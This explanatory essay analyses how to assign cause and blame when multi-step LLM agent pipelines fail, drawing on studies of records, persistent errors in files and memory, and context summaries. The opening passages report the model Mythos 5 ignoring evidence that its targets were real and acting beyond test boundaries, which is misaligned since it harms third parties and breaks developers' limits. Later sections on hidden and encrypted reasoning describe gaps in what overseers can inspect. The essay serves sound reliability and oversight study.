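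Saying "the model did it" leaves out the open connection, the missing limits on where the model could search, and the people who could have checked both. It also leaves out the developers' choices that shaped the model. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it had left some training tasks that teach appropriate boundaries out of the final version of Mythos 5, and now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

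Halpern and Hitchcock help explain why people still want to name a single cause. People tend to pick the cause that departs from what is normal. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually heavy traffic, we blame the traffic, although leaving earlier would also have helped. In these incidents both causes depart from what is normal, because test environments shouldn't be open to the internet and models shouldn't ignore evidence that a target is real.

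An incident report can name more than one cause. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* lets reviewers record a primary cause and contributing ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends finding causes by changing the agent, the harness or the environment while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the failure changes too. It also advises ruling out the environment and the evaluator before blaming the agent. This order is sensible for the refund, since checking what the tool paid takes minutes. But finding a fault in the tool doesn't rule out a fault in the agent, as both may have contributed.

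### Contribution and responsibility

Even a complete list of causes doesn't settle who is responsible. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility" measures how close an outcome came to depending on an event. Their "degree of blame" also takes into account what the agent knew beforehand. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

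Blame is therefore the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect its action to have, given what it knows. Suppose that when the payment agent decides to wait, its information implies a 10% chance that the money has already arrived and waiting will cause a loss. If that happens, its decision has a degree of responsibility of 1. Its degree of blame is only

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

If a competent agent would have checked another system first, and the result would have raised the chance to 80%, we might hold the agent to that standard and set its blame at 0.8. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may likewise depend on what a doctor should have known. This choice of standard also matters for Mythos 5, whose written reasoning mostly described the targets as simulated. That would imply little blame, but the evidence it had supported a different conclusion.

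These are technical definitions. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and available alternatives, and they don't claim to settle moral responsibility. Assigning "blame" to a model in this sense doesn't imply that the model can deserve punishment.

People can also accept responsibility without making a claim about causes. In July, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to the incidents but that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This commits Anthropic to making the fixes but doesn't establish how much each factor contributed. In the shop, replay might show that the refund tool turned $40 into $80, but the contract with the tool's supplier will determine who pays the difference.

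## Why do these problems grow with the length of the pipeline?

The refund run took six steps. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps, and a coding agent may work on the same files for weeks. In a longer run, more of what influenced the agent goes unrecorded, an error can sit in a file or a memory long before it causes harm, and an investigator has many more possible causes to test.

### What the record leaves out

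TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures how much the missing parts of a record matter. It contains 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent, a coding agent. A relay between each system and its language models saved every request and reply. The researchers then gave a GPT-4o-based judge either the full record or only parts of it.

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
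|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No task instruction, prompts, tool list or code | 57% | 23% |
| No input to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The rise from 17% to 30%, which the paper reports as a 76% improvement, is 13 percentage points, or about 29 of the 220 runs. Even with the full record, the judge missed the step in 70% of runs. Part of the gain may also come from the benchmark's use of agents' roles in assigning blame, because the judge needs the prompts to identify those roles.

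Chen and colleagues also re-examined the 184 failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, and concluded that a developer could not reliably find the responsible step in at least 21% of them.

Developers who run their own system can save most of the missing inputs, including the instructions each model received, the exact history it read and the tool results the software inserted. Someone debugging an agent on another company's platform usually can't. Neither of them can record a model's raw reasoning if its provider hides it. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company never returns the raw chain of thought. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field by default, and developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also describes hidden reasoning and optional summaries.

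Hidden reasoning matters more in long runs because it can become part of a later input. Anthropic gives developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning. They send it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. The refund agent could decide at step 2 that the customer deserves a full refund and read that decision again at step 4, but nobody at the shop could read it. OpenAI's servers drop earlier reasoning that they classify as irrelevant, so a developer can't be sure which parts the model saw.

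Long conversations create another gap, because OpenAI can compress a conversation that no longer fits in the model's input. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay as they were, but a single encrypted item replaces the model's messages, its tool calls, their results and the reasoning. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A developer who saved the originals still has them, but can't check whether the compressed item contains, for example, the date on the returns policy.

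Even with a full record, the judge found early mistakes less often than late ones, at least in Magentic-One. It found the decisive step in 8% of that system's runs when the step was in the first third, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last third. In the other two systems, its accuracy was about the same wherever the step fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's early planning mistakes become visible only after later work fails. A judge that tends to name the step where a mistake becomes visible would produce this pattern.

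### Errors that stay in files

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's earlier work affects its later work. It used 304 bugs from real Python projects, grouped into 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long. Seven models tried to fix each bug under two conditions. In one, the researchers reset the project's code and applied the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the other, the agent inherited its own earlier changes to the code. In both conditions, each bug started a new conversation.

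Success per bug fell from 58.9% with a reset repository to 36.5% with an inherited one. The drop came entirely after the first bug, as GPT-5.5's results illustrate:

| Repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs after the researchers reset the repository, so those bugs weren't harder. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 (48%) became successes with a reset. Some of those agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, but chance affects the average success rates alike in both conditions, and those rates give nearly the same share. Success averaged about 66% with a reset and 34% without, so the inherited code accounts for about 32 of the 66 percentage points of failure without a reset.

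In one chain, the correct fix for an earlier bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. It later fixed another bug correctly, but a test still failed because it had never changed the other three files. The transcript of that later session contains no wrong step. To find the cause, an investigator would have to know what the repository should have looked like at the end of an earlier session. Where the researchers could trace a failure to one shared file, missing changes outnumbered unnecessary ones by roughly nine to one, and omissions are the hardest mistakes to assign to a step.

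Letting the agent keep its earlier conversations barely helped on average, raising success to 36.9%, although GPT-5.5 gained almost five points.

The 22-point fall overstates the damage from mistakes. The later tests depend on the fixes that the project's developers made, and one can't always tell from a bug report that a wider change will be needed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a small portion of the failures. In those cases the earlier fix may have been reasonable, even though it caused the later failure.

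### Errors that stay in memory

An error can also persist in an agent's notes about a user. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a false statement into a model's reply at turn 3 of a 15-turn conversation and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. The statement could influence later turns through the notes, which the system rewrote after every turn, or through the next question from a simulated user, who might take it for granted. They could choose separately which reply, correct or false, the system used to update its notes and which one the simulated user saw.

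With both routes open, the error appeared 58 percentage points more often in the next reply than in a clean conversation, but only 4 points more often 12 turns later. It lasted longer in the memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. In another test, the researchers repaired the conversation, the memory or both before the third turn after the error, then kept asking direct questions.

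| Repair | Extra wrong answers per 100 questions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | |
| Question (the conversation so far) | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

The result in the last row is expected, because repairing both the conversation and the memory puts the system back where it would have been without the error. Correcting only the conversation left most of the effect in place, so a user who sees the agent accept a correction can't assume that the error is gone. The reductions from the two separate repairs nearly add up to the reduction from repairing both, so in this test credit could be divided between the routes with little ambiguity.

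These figures come from one small model and from conversations in which the error had definitely entered the memory. They also depend on the memory's design. In a second design, which stored each exchange as a separate entry, the false entry persisted with little decline.

The note in the shop's memory promising a full refund could likewise date from a conversation months earlier. The transcript of the refund would include the note, but not the misunderstanding that produced it.

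### Summaries that replace the history

Many agents summarise their own history when it gets too long. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 590 points at which a summary had replaced an agent's history in AppWorld. At each point, the researchers re-created the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions, several times with the recent history and several times with the summary, producing 4,640 continuations in all.

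The first action after a summary was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be blocked. Over five actions, each summary led to an average of about half an extra blocked or repeated action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced this average from the released data, and they also note that nobody measured whether the re-created states matched the originals.

In another test, Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next action 24 times under different versions of its history and compared each set with the actions it chose with the full history. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the difference was 0.149 when the newest events were kept in full, 0.233 when they were summarised and 0.289 when they were left out. By this rough measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the newest events' influence.

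*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then reports longer tests, with nine continuations to the end of the task both with and without each of 197 summaries. In 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 summaries made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Chance alone should have produced about as many rises as falls. But 27 of the 130 summaries in successful runs also lowered the success rate, so a run's failure is a poor guide to whether a particular summary did any harm.

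The same paper proves that the losses from individual summaries add up. Let Hₜ be the fall in the success rate caused by the summary at step t, measured with the earlier summaries in place and the later ones switched off. Then

success without summaries − success with summaries = E[ Σ Hₜ ],

where E is the average over runs. If a run's three summaries lower success by 2, 10 and 3 points on average, summarising costs 15 points in total. Unlike the Shapley value, this needs no averaging over orders, because the summaries already occur in a fixed order. The share of a later summary still depends on what the earlier ones left out.

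A failure may be caused by something other than a step in the pipeline, such as the time between two messages. The caching bug in Claude Code threw away the model's earlier reasoning only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. InfoQ reports that Anthropic released the faulty change on 26 March 2026 and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic connects the bug to the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. A transcript could show each odd choice without identifying the idle period as the trigger.

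### How the number of tests grows

Replay can reveal some of these distant causes, but only if someone tests the right step. For a 66-step run with five continuations and five controls per step, testing every step takes

66 × (5 + 5) = 660 continuations.

These tests miss cases where either of two steps is enough to cause the outcome on its own, so a careful investigator would also change steps in pairs. With 66 steps, there are 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 pairs. At five continuations per pair, testing them all takes 10,725 continuations, even without controls.

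| Steps in the run | Every step, with controls | Every pair, without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 75 |
| 66 | 660 | 10,725 |
| 132 | 1,320 | 43,230 |

Longer runs also have longer continuations. If all 660 continue to the step where the original run ended, they contain 22,110 steps in total, 335 times as many as the original run. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples that total.

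More tests also produce more false alarms. If useless repairs beat their controls by two or more successes 11% of the time, as in the earlier example, about seven of 66 harmless steps would look responsible.

Investigators can run fewer continuations by concentrating on the most likely causes. In their second paper, Min and colleagues test every summary once with a control, keep the half that look most harmful, test those again, and repeat. For 66 steps this takes about 230 continuations, compared with 396 for testing every step three times. But if a step lowers the success rate from 80% to 40%, a single comparison has only a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of showing a success without it and a failure with it, so the first round can discard a real cause. If two steps are each enough to cause the failure, it can discard both.

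Chen and colleagues test at most three suspect steps and watch only the next three steps, because longer continuations brought in more unrelated variation. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but it can't detect an effect that appears 30 steps later. Long runs are also harder to restore because they usually involve more hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that all three limit the accuracy of a replay.

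### Ten links in a chain

A complete explanation of a long run has many links. The search returned the old policy, the agent copied an amount into its notes, a summary kept the amount but dropped its source, and so on until the payment. If there are ten links, and each is explained correctly with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

To be 90% sure of the whole chain, an investigator would need to be about 99% sure of each link.

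Real links aren't independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. It would be 0.9 if mistakes always occurred together, for example because misreading one date makes every link wrong. It would be 0 if an investigator only ever had time to check nine of the ten links and always got the unchecked one wrong.

Mistakes probably tend to cluster, because some runs are easier to explain than others. Suppose each link in a ten-link chain is correct 98% of the time in half the runs and 82% of the time in the other half. The average is still 90%, but the whole chain is correct in about 48% of runs, compared with 35% if mistakes were spread evenly and independently. Clustering therefore probably makes fully correct chains more common, though missing records could lower the 90% average.

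Even if every link in a causal chain is correct, the first event may not have caused the last. Suppose a bad search makes the refund agent hand the case to a colleague, who pays the correct $40. The search caused the handover, and the handover prevented an overpayment. But with a good search the agent would have paid $40 itself, so the search made no difference to the amount. An investigator can test the whole chain at once by changing the first event and observing the final payment, although this doesn't explain how any effect came about.

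### Do separate components make explanation easier?

A pipeline also has an advantage over a single model call, because its components exchange messages that an engineer can often read and change. In the experiments on persistent errors, researchers could reset a repository or restore a memory because both exist outside the model. It is much harder to change one belief inside a neural network without changing anything else.

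Separate components also let engineers narrow down a fault without any replay. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested several memory systems for agents and evaluated their memory search separately from their final answers. Across three of the systems, 61–62% of errors occurred after the search had found the right memory. But the systems differed widely when a memory conflicted with other evidence: 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after a successful search, while 95.7% of LightMem's followed a failed one. An engineer would therefore first check LightMem's search and A-Mem's use of the memories it found. This split doesn't prove what caused each error, because after a failed search the model might have answered wrongly even with the right memory. The engineer can test that by inserting the memory and asking again.

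Good records can also shorten the search for an error that began much earlier. *MemTrace* (2026) logs a memory system's operations as a graph, so an investigator can trace a wrong answer back to the update that created the memory it relied on.

Length would hardly matter if an engineer could always tell whether a run had already gone wrong. They could check the middle step, then the middle of the half that contains the fault, and so find one bad step among 66 in at most seven checks. This works when the error is easy to recognise and persists, such as a wrong amount in a database, but it works badly when a language model has to recognise the error from the transcript. On TraceElephant, judges that searched by halves identified the right step 12.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for judges that read the whole record.

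The advantage also depends on readable messages. An engineer can delete an encrypted history, but can't change one fact in it and see what effect that has. Developers who want to run that test have to write the agent's summaries in plain text themselves and save every version.
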